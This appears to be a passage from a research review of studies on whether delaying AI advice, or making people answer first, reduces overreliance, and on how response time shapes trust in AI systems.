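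### Time pressure

Requiring people to answer before they see advice might matter more when they are in a hurry, because they have less time to reconsider a suggestion they have already seen. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using puzzles in which people followed a set of rules to prescribe medicines for sick aliens based on the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Overreliance here means giving the AI's answer when it was second-best or wrong.

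In the larger of the two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with countdown timers on the screen. The table leaves out the groups that had no advice or a mixture of the two orders.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, advice first | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No timers, answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Timers, advice first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Timers, answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

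Without timers, answering before seeing the advice made no significant difference to accuracy, speed or overreliance. With timers, people who saw the advice first were faster and overrelied on it more, but accuracy still did not differ significantly.

Overreliance fell by 15 points but accuracy rose by only 2, partly because only 40% of the recommendations were second-best or wrong. The fall therefore changed people's answers on about 6% of puzzles. Second-best medicines also earned half marks, so rejecting one gained less than rejecting a wrong one, and some people who rejected bad advice presumably chose a wrong answer instead.

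The extra time needed to answer first more than offset any gain in accuracy. At these speeds, someone who saw the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earn roughly 22 points, while someone who answered first would finish 22 and earn roughly 17. An emergency department with a queue might prefer to show the advice first, unless the additional errors were dangerous.

The other experiment, with 159 people, alternated timed and untimed blocks. Even without timers, answering before seeing advice took longer (65 seconds against 48) and did not improve accuracy. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked under a timer kept up their pace after it disappeared, so the untimed blocks were not a clean test of unhurried decisions.

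Answering first may also help some people more than the averages show. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who overrelied on the advice more and those who overrelied less. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who overrelied more were 55% accurate when the advice came first and 70% accurate when they had to answer first. Those who overrelied less did about equally well in both orders and were faster with the advice first. The analysis was exploratory and sorted people by their behaviour in the same experiment, so the 15-point gain needs to be tested in a new one. If the gain is confirmed, a system could identify people who overrely early in a session and require only them to answer first, since those who overrelied in the first half tended to do so in the second.

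Answering first may also be more useful than the results from the alien puzzles suggest. The puzzles were unfamiliar and required step-by-step reasoning, so most participants were probably already thinking deliberately. Requiring an answer can help more when people would otherwise decide at a glance.

### Could a wait do the same job?

Those who favour delay can reply that waiting requires no extra input from users. Recording an answer can be most of the work, as it was for the radiologists, who had 33 findings to mark, and people who have finished a task may not welcome being asked to reopen it. The radiologists who answered first said the AI had helped on 17% of images, compared with 36% among those who had its assessment from the start. They also rated it 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2 in the other group, although both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.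 The first difference could be due to chance because there were so few participants, but both differences fit Fogliato and colleagues' explanation that the second step forced people to stop and reassess work they had just completed.

Professionals may object to answering before they see advice, even when it helps them. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight professional sleep scorers to mark brief arousals in overnight recordings. The scorers either had the AI's help from the start or used it to check scoring they had already done. Their arousal counts were more accurate with the later check, but the work took longer, and most preferred help from the start.

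A wait also leaves the user's first view tentative. Someone who has only thought "about 400" has no stated answer to defend, so she may more readily accept a better estimate. If committing to an answer makes people stubborn, a wait could preserve some of the benefit of independent thought with less of the stubbornness. But a tentative view is also easier to abandon when the advice is wrong.

This evidence compares answering first with getting advice immediately, so it doesn't show that people would tolerate a wait better than a compulsory answer. Users have disliked waiting for computers since the first studies of response time. Answering first also has an advantage over a fixed wait, because the delay adjusts to the user. Someone who works out the answer in five seconds can enter it and move on, while a fixed 30-second wait holds up everyone equally.

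No direct comparison of the two remedies appears to have had enough participants to show which works better. Buçinca and colleagues included both a wait and an answer-first condition, which they called "update", but as Kokje and colleagues point out, they reported the results of their different designs together. The two orders differed by about 2 percentage points of accuracy in the alien experiment, and a wait and a required answer may well differ by less, so a proper test would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 77%, it would need roughly 7,000 independent decisions in each group, or more than 230 people making 30 decisions each. The true number of people would be higher because decisions by the same person are not independent.

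## The view that delay changes impressions more than accuracy

On this third view, people treat response time as a clue to quality because they usually can't check the advice itself, so a delay raises or lowers their trust in the system without making them any better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Advocates of a wait and of a required first answer both want users to think about the case before they see the advice, but a user who waits ten seconds for a suggestion may spend that time thinking about the system instead, and conclude that it is struggling or taking care.

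Such a delay can still raise accuracy along with overreliance. If acceptance rises by d points for right and wrong advice alike, accuracy in a yes-or-no task changes by

p·d − (1 − p)·d = (2p − 1)·d

If 85% of the advice is right (p = 85%) and d is 10 points, accuracy rises by 7 points and overreliance by 10. People should accept fewer wrong suggestions if they use the wait to think, and more if the wait only leaves them more impressed.

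In the jelly-bean study, which varied the quality of the algorithm, slower responses did not make people follow bad algorithms more. This counts against the simplest version of the view. Most other studies of response time held the quality of the advice constant or used tasks with no right answer, so they can show that a delay changes impressions, but not that it leaves judgment unchanged.

### Slowness as a sign of trouble

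*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people in total. In the first two, online participants imagined working in university admissions or sales, where they had to consult either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast. They learned that each prediction had come, for example, "immediately" or "after a long pause", and rated how accurate they thought it was. They rated the algorithm's slow predictions as less accurate than its fast ones, but the colleague's slow predictions as more accurate.

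The content of the predictions could not have caused the difference. Participants in the first study saw no predictions, only descriptions of how quickly they had arrived, and participants in the second saw sales forecasts that the experimenters had picked at random.

The third study, with 486 people, examined why slowness affected ratings of the colleague and the algorithm differently. Most participants thought that predicting sales was easy for an algorithm (79%) and difficult for a person (81%). They assumed that a slow prediction had taken more effort in both cases, but they treated effort as a sign of accuracy only in the colleague. On a seven-point scale, slowness raised the colleague's average rating by 1.51 points, from 3.34 to 4.85, and lowered the algorithm's by only 0.22, from 4.91 to 4.69.

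This explains why slowness doesn't help an algorithm, but not why slowness hurts it. Efendić and colleagues speculate that people take slowness as a sign of a bug. In another of their studies, which fits that idea, they asked 200 people how likely they would be to disregard the algorithm and consult a colleague instead. The average was 3.90 out of 7 after a slow prediction and 3.48 after a fast one. A separate group, who were told nothing about speed, averaged 3.54. People seem to have penalised slowness without giving extra credit for speed.

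In a study of football predictions, the penalty for slow forecasts grew with experience. Each participant saw twelve forecasts that were either all fast or all slow. Ratings of slow forecasts were 0.44 points lower than ratings of fast ones on the first match and 0.78 points lower on the last. The gap widened mostly because ratings of the slow algorithm kept falling.

In the final study, participants saw twelve football predictions, each with a response time of roughly 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds, and chose three to bet on, earning five pence for each that came true. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their choices. Participants in the United States, who knew less about English football than those in Britain, favoured fast predictions more strongly (68% against 59%), as one would expect if people rely on speed when they have little other information.

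The experimenters assigned response times at random, so fast predictions were no more likely to come true than slow ones. Choosing by speed therefore neither helped nor hurt participants' accuracy on average. If a real system took longer over harder cases, speed would be a partial clue to accuracy, so choosing by speed would affect users' accuracy. Efendić and colleagues checked which predictions came true in order to pay participants, but they don't report how often participants chose correctly.

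### Slowness as a sign of effort

Users can also value a system more when it takes longer. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) had 266 people search for the same flight on a simulated travel website. Everyone got the same results, some immediately and others after a wait of 10 to 60 seconds. During the wait, one group saw only a progress bar, while another also saw a changing list of the airline sites being searched and the fares found so far. Those who saw the list valued the service at 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the progress bar. The labor illusion is this tendency to value a service more when its work is visible.

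The benefit came from the display. In both groups, people tended to value the service less as the wait grew. In a second experiment, 118 people tried two competing sites, one instant and one slow, then chose between them. When the slow site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after 60 seconds. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60.

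Seeing the site work seemed to matter more to people than how much work it did. Buell and Norton told some people the site was searching 3 other sites and others that it was searching 36, and found no significant difference in how much the two groups valued the service. They think visible effort makes customers grateful, and that gratitude makes them value the service. This is plausible for a travel site but may be less so for a risk score.

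The illusion also depends on the quality of the result. On a simulated dating site, showing the work raised people's ratings of the service when the match had an attractive photograph and lowered them when the photograph was unattractive. People rated the service 2.10 out of 7 when an unattractive match followed a 30-second display of effort, compared with 3.24 when the same match appeared instantly. They could see that the match was poor. People often can't tell whether a medical or financial recommendation is poor, so a display of effort might improve its reputation whether it is right or wrong. This is a conjecture, because the experiments measured opinions of a service, not whether people followed advice.

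Chatbot users can infer effort even without such a display. Tan and colleagues gave 240 people writing or advice tasks with waits of 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and showed only a pulsing cursor during the wait, with no "thinking" label. The average thoughtfulness rating was 5.76 out of 7 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. Better answers can't explain the higher ratings after longer waits, because the study used the same model throughout and assigned the waits at random.

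Usefulness ratings were also higher after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19), but not after 20. This result is weaker because usefulness was one of seven ratings, and five of them, including trust in the information, showed no effect of delay. The tasks, such as inventing a slogan or commenting on a friend's career plans, had no correct answers, so the experiment measured perceived quality rather than decision accuracy.

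Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 said in their comments that they took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. About 14% suspected a technical problem. Only five described using the time themselves, for example to plan the next question or reread the instructions. The comments answered a question about how the delays affected participants' use and opinion of the assistant, so others may have used the time without saying so. Still, the comments offer little support for the idea that people will use an unexplained delay to think productively.

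### When people follow slow advice more

Ratings don't show whether people act on their impressions. *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion* (Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues, 2023) measured what people did with advice. In a laboratory, 116 students each made nine estimates, which covered the number of chocolate lentils in a glass, the weight of football players and the length of car journeys. After recording a first estimate, they watched a loading bar for either 2 or 10 seconds, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their answer. Half had only a picture, which the researchers expected to encourage quick, intuitive thinking. The other half also had reference figures, which were meant to encourage slower calculation.

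The students who waited longer followed the advice more. With only a picture, students moved on average 45% of the way towards the advice after the short delay and about 51% after the long one. With reference figures, they moved about 48% and 54%. Lebedeva and colleagues had expected the reverse when there were reference figures, because they thought calculation would seem easy for a machine and a delay would therefore look like a fault.

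The evidence is not strong. The p-values were 0.03 and 0.07, and the tests treated a student's nine estimates as unrelated, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The difference was significant only for the lentils. For football players and car journeys, the long delay raised advice-taking by between 1 and 4 percentage points, and none of these increases was distinguishable from chance.

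If this effect is real, the students can't have used the delay to form an answer, because they had already given one and the task was off the screen while the loading bar ran. That favours the view that the delay changed their impression of the AI. But their ratings of the advice's quality tended to be slightly lower after the longer wait, and almost none of the differences were significant.

Another possibility is that the slower system slowed students down, and they gave its advice more consideration when it came. People can follow slow advice more without thinking it is better. Students spent 2 to 3 seconds longer on their revision after the ten-second delay than after the two-second one, not counting the delay itself, but nobody tested that difference.

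This experiment did record accuracy. Lebedeva's dissertation, *Behavioural Aspects of Human-AI Interaction in Theory and Application*, reprints the study, and its tables give the average and spread of the students' errors in each group. The typical (root-mean-square) errors of the final estimates, calculated from those figures, are as follows.

| | First estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only, 2 seconds | 34% | 24% |
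| Picture only, 10 seconds | 33% | 21% |
| With reference figures, 2 seconds | 24% | 16% |
| With reference figures, 10 seconds | 29% | 15% |

Students who waited longer ended up slightly closer to the truth, although the researchers did not test whether delay affected accuracy. Relying more on the advice was almost bound to improve their estimates somewhat, because it was always exactly 10% above or below the true value. Anyone whose first estimate was much further off would gain by moving towards it. Because none of the advice was bad, the experiment can't show whether the delay made students better at judging advice or only more likely to follow it.

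### The same text at different speeds

The largest effect of delivery on opinion was found on compar:IA, the French chatbot-comparison website. From March 2026 the site stored answers to repeated questions to save money. When a visitor typed a question that a model had already answered, the site randomly either replayed an old answer or had the model write a new one. Chen and colleagues used this random choice as a natural experiment. The site's developers meant replays to look like new answers being written, but a programming fault cut the pauses short. The typical replay filled the screen in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a typical new answer to the same set of questions.

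Replaying a stored answer all at once lowered its chance of winning a non-tied vote by 25.8 percentage points. Random assignment made replayed and new answers comparable on average, and comparing identical texts removed any remaining difference in wording. Voters labeled the same text incorrect 7 percentage points more often when it arrived all at once, which is the clearest evidence that delivery alone can change how good an answer seems. The labels were optional, though, so voters may have chosen them to justify a preference they already had.

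A replay is faster than a new answer, but readers also don't see the text unfold and have less time to follow it, so this result doesn't show that waiting is a benefit. Part of the penalty also came from contrast with a neighbouring answer that was still appearing. When both answers were replays, each still drew fewer approving reactions than new answers did, but the gap was about half as large.

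To study waiting time without that change in display, Chen and colleagues used days when a model's provider was congested. They worked out how long each model usually took to write an answer of a given length, then used other visitors' delays with the same model on the same day to predict how much slower than usual an answer would be. Because this congestion has little to do with what a particular visitor asks, they could separate the effect of waiting from the effect of the question's difficulty.

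Users showed no detectable preference for slower answers. Doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning the vote by an estimated −5.4 to +1.4 percentage points. This does not contradict Tan and colleagues, who found higher ratings after a 9-second wait, because they delayed the first word, while congestion lengthened the time to the last one. Compar:IA also shows neither answer until both models have begun writing, so a late start by one model delays both answers, and a vote between them can't fully measure the effect of that delay.

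### The cost in lost questions

In 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, each doubling of the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23%. Most of the drop came from very long waits. Visitors were about equally likely to continue across the fastest 80% of conversations, where typical waits ran from 10 to 40 seconds. In the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, they were 3.6 percentage points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth.

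Chen and colleagues also examined 4.4 million ChatGPT replies in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free website. A typical reply there took 6 seconds, and most of the loss appeared as soon as replies were slower than the very fastest. But congestion had no clear effect on users of the GPT-4 generation of models. People seem to judge a delay partly by what they are used to, so a designer can't use either website to set a safe number of seconds.

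Tan and colleagues found no such effect in their logs, perhaps because their participants were paid to finish three tasks, while visitors to a public website could leave. A few participants who waited 20 seconds said, though, that they put more into each prompt to avoid another wait.

Users who don't ask a follow-up question aren't necessarily worse off, since the first answer may have been enough. But for someone deciding whether to accept advice, a follow-up is one of the few ways to check it. If a pause makes people less willing to ask "why?", it could reduce scrutiny while making the advice look more considered. No experiment described here measured both effects.

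### Why the results point in different directions

The studies' findings conflict on whether slowness helps or harms a system's reputation, and the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the conflict to any single cause.

| Study | Delays compared | What people saw | Effect of the longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buell and Norton | None, or 30 to 60 seconds | A progress bar alone | Fewer people chose the service than its instant rival |
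| Buell and Norton | None, or 30 to 60 seconds | A progress bar and the work in progress | More people chose the service than its instant rival |
| Efendić and colleagues | "Immediately" or "after a long pause"; about 2 or 12 seconds | A description of the delay | Algorithm seemed less accurate |
| Lebedeva and colleagues | 2 or 10 seconds | A loading bar | People followed the advice more |
| Tan and colleagues | 2, 9 or 20 seconds | A pulsing cursor | Answers seemed more thoughtful |
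| Chen and colleagues | Usual or congested | Text appearing gradually | No detectable change in votes |

Task difficulty is the only explanation with direct experimental support. In two further experiments with 100 people each, Efendić and colleagues described some predictions as easy, because nine or ten useful facts were available, and others as very difficult, because there were only one or two. People rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones when the predictions were described as difficult. For easy predictions, slowness lowered the ratings in one experiment and made no difference in the other. These results combine ratings of human and algorithmic advisers, and the samples were too small to show much about algorithms alone.

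If a delay works because people think the task is difficult for the AI, it should help most on tasks they consider hard for it. The students' estimates loosely fit this prediction. Counting lentils in a photograph may look harder for a computer than measuring a route, which satellite navigation does every day, and the longer delay had its clearest effect on the lentil estimates. But the researchers never asked how difficult the students thought each task was for the AI. The students were also least confident about the lentils, which could equally explain why the delay changed those estimates more.

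Another reason, Lebedeva and colleagues suggest, is that "after a long pause" may make readers imagine a delay much longer than ten seconds. The phrase also implies that the pause was unusual, whereas a loading bar that always takes ten seconds soon looks normal. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because people in the football experiment saw exact times and still preferred the faster predictions. However, they only read about those times. Someone who reads that a computer took twelve seconds hasn't experienced a wait that they need to interpret, and may simply compare the number with how long computers usually take.

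The display shown during a delay also does not consistently predict how users respond. A bare progress bar made a travel site less attractive, but students still followed advice more when they saw a bare loading bar. These are different outcomes, and someone might find a service annoying and still follow its recommendations.

Chatbots that visibly "think" before answering may have taught people to associate slowness with care. Among the newer results, this could explain the one from Tan and colleagues' experiment, but the jelly-bean study dates from 2019, and the students in Paderborn took part in October and November 2022, before most people had used such systems. The results were already mixed in 2020. In a supplementary study, Efendić and colleagues described their advisers as having average expertise, and participants rated slow predictions as more accurate whether they came from a person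 or an algorithm.

Whether a delay raises or lowers trust therefore seems to depend on what people expect of a particular machine doing a particular job. A designer who adds ten seconds to raise trust could easily lower it, and would need to test the delay with the actual users and task.

### Is an artificial delay deceptive?

If a delay works by making a system look careful, it gives users a false belief. In their discussion of ethics, Tan and colleagues use the term "performative deliberation" for hesitation or slow pacing that leads people to credit a system with reasoning it did not do. Users can't easily notice this, because they can't see how long the computation took. Novices may also be more likely than experts to overtrust a slow answer.

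In the meal experiment, the message that the AI was processing the image was untrue, because the researchers had simulated the AI. The developers of compar:IA wrote code to replay stored answers with small delays "to mimic real streaming behavior", and the replays looked different only because of the fault in that code. Neither case need involve a bad motive, since the researchers wanted people to think and the developers wanted a consistent interface.

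A delay that gives a false impression of care is a poor way to prevent errors, because it makes people more willing to accept the system's wrong suggestions as well as its right ones. Some designers defend benevolent deception, in which a system misleads users for their own good. But even a motive as strong as preventing a wrong diagnosis is at best a partial defence, and the deception is hardest to justify when it increases overreliance, the problem that the delay is meant to solve.

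Tan and colleagues suggest that developers might slow down a writing assistant that could answer faster, and that a message such as "analyzing your request" can help people accept the wait. That message is false if the answer is already finished. As a remedy, they suggest telling users when a designer has chosen the pace to influence them, or letting users control it. A delay from real computation needs much less explanation.

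An interface could easily disclose the delay with a message such as "The suggestion is ready. It will appear in 15 seconds so that you can look at the case first." If the pause helps because people use it to think about the case, this message should do no harm and might help by telling them what the time is for. But the message should remove most of the effect if the pause helps because the system seems to be working hard.

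Disclosing the delay would therefore be a useful experiment as well as an ethical safeguard. Chen and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, a version for chatbots. Everyone would see the same answer on the same schedule, but half would learn that software sets the pace independently of the model's work. Participants would rate how likely a particular claim in the answer is to be correct before giving an overall opinion. Researchers could make the same comparison in a decision task by recording how often people accept right and wrong suggestions. This could show whether a pause still improves judgment when people know it doesn't reflect the model's effort.

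Even a disclosed pause takes time from people who may not want to give it, and designs that force users to slow down tend to be unpopular. In an emergency department, a fifteen-second delay could matter even if the screen explains it clearly. Designers could let users skip the pause, but the people most inclined to accept advice without checking it might also be the most likely to skip it.

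## Does waiting alone stop people accepting wrong advice?

Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment is the main test of waiting as a form of cognitive forcing, because they deliberately gave people wrong suggestions and recorded how often people accepted them. Each answer named an ingredient to remove and its replacement. Someone guessing from the menus would find the main source of carbohydrate 10% of the time and get the whole answer right about 1% of the time.

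The simulated AI identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of meals. In the others, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates, which was a low-carbohydrate food. It also listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who looked carefully at the plate could notice that the rice, for example, was missing from the list.

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 online workers and analysed 199. They dropped 49 who kept choosing foods that weren't on the plate and 12 who had used only exploratory designs that the paper leaves out. Each participant worked through 13 meals with one design and 13 with another. The first meal in each set was practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other twelve.

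The paper reports six conditions. In one, participants had no AI. In two, they saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. The other three were forcing designs. In the first, participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the second, they recorded an answer before seeing it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the AI seemed to be processing the image.

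Neither the text nor the figure caption specifies whether the photograph stayed on the screen during the 30 seconds. It presumably did, since Buçinca and colleagues expected users to form a hypothesis while waiting.

### When the AI was wrong

The table shows how participants did at finding the main source of carbohydrate.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
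| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made some other mistake when the AI was wrong | – | 27% | 26% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, people working alone found the main source about half the time, while people with immediate advice found it one time in twelve. Forcing closed a little under half of this gap. The improvement came from people following the AI less, since they made other mistakes about as often with forcing as with immediate advice.

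Over all meals, though, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. The percentages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. By the accuracy identity, a gain of 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and a loss of 5 points on the rest almost cancel out. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test the 5-point loss, which could be partly chance, but we would expect such a loss if forcing made people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

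The results were weaker for the whole answer, which also required choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly raised the share of correct whole answers from 3% to 9%. But by this measure, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant. Over all meals, people got 35% of whole answers right with immediate advice and 33% with forcing.

### One average for three designs

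The only published figures for the wait average it with the two other forcing designs, which had advantages that the wait lacked. In the on-demand design, participants who didn't click the button never saw the wrong suggestion, so the design could reduce overreliance just by reducing exposure. In the answer-first design, participants had at least entered an answer of their own before seeing the suggestion. In the wait design, everyone saw the suggestion after 30 seconds, whether or not they had thought about the meal.

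Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, but the experiment was too small to show that they worked equally well. The analysis covers 663 decisions on wrong advice across five designs. If participants were spread evenly, each design had about 44 people making about 133 of these decisions.

The result is some evidence that the wait helped a little, but it is compatible with the wait helping much less than the other two forcing designs, or just as much. If the wait had done nothing, leaving people correct on 8% of these meals, the other two designs would have had to average about 37% to produce the combined 27%. The experiment would probably have detected a gap that wide. If the wait had produced about half of the average gain, raising the figure to 18%, the other two would have averaged about 32%, and an experiment of this size would have had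 roughly even odds of missing the difference.

Researchers usually cite the finding without this qualification. Bucinca's doctoral dissertation, *Worker-Centric AI for Decision Support* (2025), says that cognitive forcing functions as a group significantly reduce overreliance, which is accurate but doesn't tell a designer which one to use. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) say the experiment required users to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, although none of the three designs did that.

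### Who benefited

A wait gives people time to think, so it might mainly help those who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues measured this trait with four questions and divided participants at the median score.

When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people both high and low in need for cognition find the main source of carbohydrate. The share who were correct rose from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The groups differed more on the whole answer. The share who got it right rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group, and only the high group's improvement was significant. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing might widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't.

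The evidence for a widening gap is weak. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't show that the groups differ. The high group gained about 6 points more on the whole answer, but each of the four averages has a standard error of about 2 points, so this difference could well be due to chance.

Other studies provide some support. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that a larger experiment on scepticism towards ChatGPT's answers found a similar effect. If the pattern is real, a wait may help least the people who are least inclined to spend it thinking.

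A less expected result is that, when advice was immediate, people high in need for cognition followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for people low in it. The low group would look more careful if only overreliance were measured, but they were no better at finding the right ingredient and made other mistakes more often (38% against 16%).

### What people thought of it

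Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They liked the forcing designs slightly less (3.62 against 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91), but neither difference was significant. They liked the forcing designs more than working without AI, which scored 3.13.

Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off between effectiveness and acceptability, based partly on correlations. When the AI was wrong, people did worse in the conditions they liked and trusted more. Some of this correlation would appear under any design, because people who trust an AI accept more of its mistakes. It therefore doesn't show that a design has to be unpopular to be effective.

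People high in need for cognition seemed to benefit most from forcing, but it lowered their trust from 3.89 to 3.56 and their liking from 3.75 to 3.44. Both drops were significant, while ratings in the low group didn't change significantly. A product team that relied on satisfaction scores might remove the feature because of complaints from the users it seemed to help most.

Buçinca and colleagues don't give separate ratings for the wait, so we can't tell from their results whether people dislike waiting more or less than answering first. Work on chatbots suggests that people often ignore or resent an unexplained wait. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, 63 of the 140 people who noticed a delay said it had little or no effect on them. Ten described impatience, frustration, distraction or a loss of focus, and five described using the time to think or plan.

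Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, considered hiding each reply until a long waiting period had passed, but dropped the idea before testing it with users because they thought a long lockout was out of proportion to a short exchange and might feel punitive. Their untested judgement may not apply to a medical or legal decision that someone makes only a few times a day. Communications of the ACM reports a similar view, that professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate friction that would make consumers abandon a product.

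Chen and Gero tested six other ways of making a chatbot harder to use, with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One version showed the reply for only 15 seconds at a time, and another made users draft their own response before the model replied. All six increased workload and the time people took, and made people feel that the writing was more their own. But they didn't consistently improve people's memory of the material, and Chen and Gero concluded that extra effort helped only when it went into the task instead of into managing the interface. Waiting alone doesn't direct users' effort to either.

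Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving the most effective cognitive forcing for the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. Buçinca's dissertation extends this idea to systems that learn from experience which kind of help to offer and when, depending on the person and the context. Such a system could use a wait sparingly, but its designers would first need to know how the wait affects users' decisions.

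### Later tests of a wait

No later study adequately replicates the wait condition. An adequate replication would randomly assign people to receive advice immediately or after a wait, change nothing else, and report how often each group accepted right and wrong suggestions. Several recent experiments test something similar, and readers could easily mistake them for replications.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, come closest in one respect to isolating the effect of waiting, because they tested a wait before advice separately from other designs. Participants answered 30 two-option school science questions, and 30 people used each version of the system. They answered each question before and after seeing the AI's prediction and its confidence, then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The simulated AI was right about 71% of the time,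 and people alone about 67%.

In one version, whenever a participant's trust fell below 5, they saw a ten-second message that the AI was thinking before they got the next suggestion. The message was false, since the AI did no extra reasoning. Showing the message didn't noticeably reduce how often people relied on the AI when they shouldn't have or failed to rely on it when they should have, and it didn't improve their accuracy.

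This is weak evidence on whether a wait prevents overreliance. Participants had already recorded an answer, so they didn't need the ten seconds to form one. Srinivasan and Thomason also showed the message only to people whose trust was low, hoping to make them take good advice more seriously. The result is better evidence against the idea that a system can win back doubtful users by appearing to work harder. For people whose trust was high, a ten-second pause after the advice did reduce overreliance.

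The same paper gives a reason not to impose a wait on everyone. In a separate experiment, doctors rejected 68% of correct diagnoses that differed from their own when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times. If a wait made doctors with low trust more independent, it could make their decisions worse.

*Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* seems at first to offer direct evidence against delay. Nguyen and Do gave 151 students in Hanoi a reading question and a language model's confident but deliberately wrong answer. Of the 49 students who saw the answer immediately, 45% chose correctly, compared with 21% of the 42 in a "delayed answer" condition.

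But students in that condition answered both before and after seeing the model's answer, so this was an answer-first design under another name. The study also has serious weaknesses as a test of answering first:

- Everyone answered the same single question, so the result may depend on that passage and its answer options.
- Nguyen and Do assigned students to groups by asking them to pick the top option in a shuffled list, which relied on the students to follow the instruction.
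- They tested only whether forcing improved accuracy. Their p-value of 0.99 therefore reflects a difference in the opposite direction, for which a two-sided test would give about 0.02.
- When they compared students' answers before and after the advice, they apparently used a test meant for two separate groups of people.

The reported statistics imply that 15 of the 42 students were right before they saw the model's answer and 9 were right afterwards. About 36% were right on their own, already fewer than the 45% in the group that saw the wrong answer immediately, so part of the gap between the groups existed before these students saw the advice. A third group received guidance before answering, but Nguyen and Do describe this guidance as pointing to the correct answer in one place and to the wrong one in another. The study illustrates that people can give up a correct answer they have already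 recorded, but it provides no evidence about waiting.

### Delay with and without engagement

*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent attempt to separate the effect of a delay from the effect of what people do during it. The analysis covered 398 people who wrote a short essay on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group had no AI, and a second could have a chatbot write text for them from the start. A third group could do this only once their own draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. Each person in the fourth group got access after the same delay as someone in the third, regardless of what they had written.

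Afterwards, everyone judged eight AI-written passages without help. Half of the passages misreported the sources or drew conclusions that the sources didn't support. People who had earned access to the chatbot by writing finished this task faster and classified the errors better than people who had only had to wait, but both groups were about equally good at noticing that a passage contained an error. The first group had also sent the chatbot more prompts while writing, so the requirement hadn't put them off using it.

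This is weak evidence that a delay works better when it depends on what the user has done. Su and colleagues recruited the time-delay group later and separately, so the two groups may have differed for reasons unrelated to the design. The delay was also very different from watching a processing message for 30 seconds. Participants had an essay to write and could talk throughout to a version of the chatbot that guided them without writing for them, so even those who only had to let time pass were probably thinking about the subject.

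The study was also not designed to show whether a delay alone is better than no delay. Its two main comparisons tested the engagement design against immediate access and against the time delay. Judging a finished passage for errors is also a different task from deciding whether to accept a suggestion on a case of one's own.

Su and colleagues cite two other studies of writing and reasoning. In one, writers who developed their own ideas before getting a language model's help produced more original ideas than writers who had its help from the start. In the other, early access to a model helped critical thinking when people were short of time, but could impair it when they had enough. Both studies looked at people who worked on the task before getting help, so they are more direct evidence for independent work than for waiting.

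### Which kind of interruption works

If an interruption helped only by slowing people down, what they did during it shouldn't matter much. Ghosh and colleagues provide some evidence that it does matter, although their experiment had no group that simply waited. In the experiment, 214 people used AI for writing tasks such as summarising product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, a second answered questions about what would happen if a step in the plan changed, a third answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

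Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental load. Adding the "what if" questions didn't help further and may have done harm, even though it presumably made the interruption longer. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a forcing design by asking users which one they prefer.

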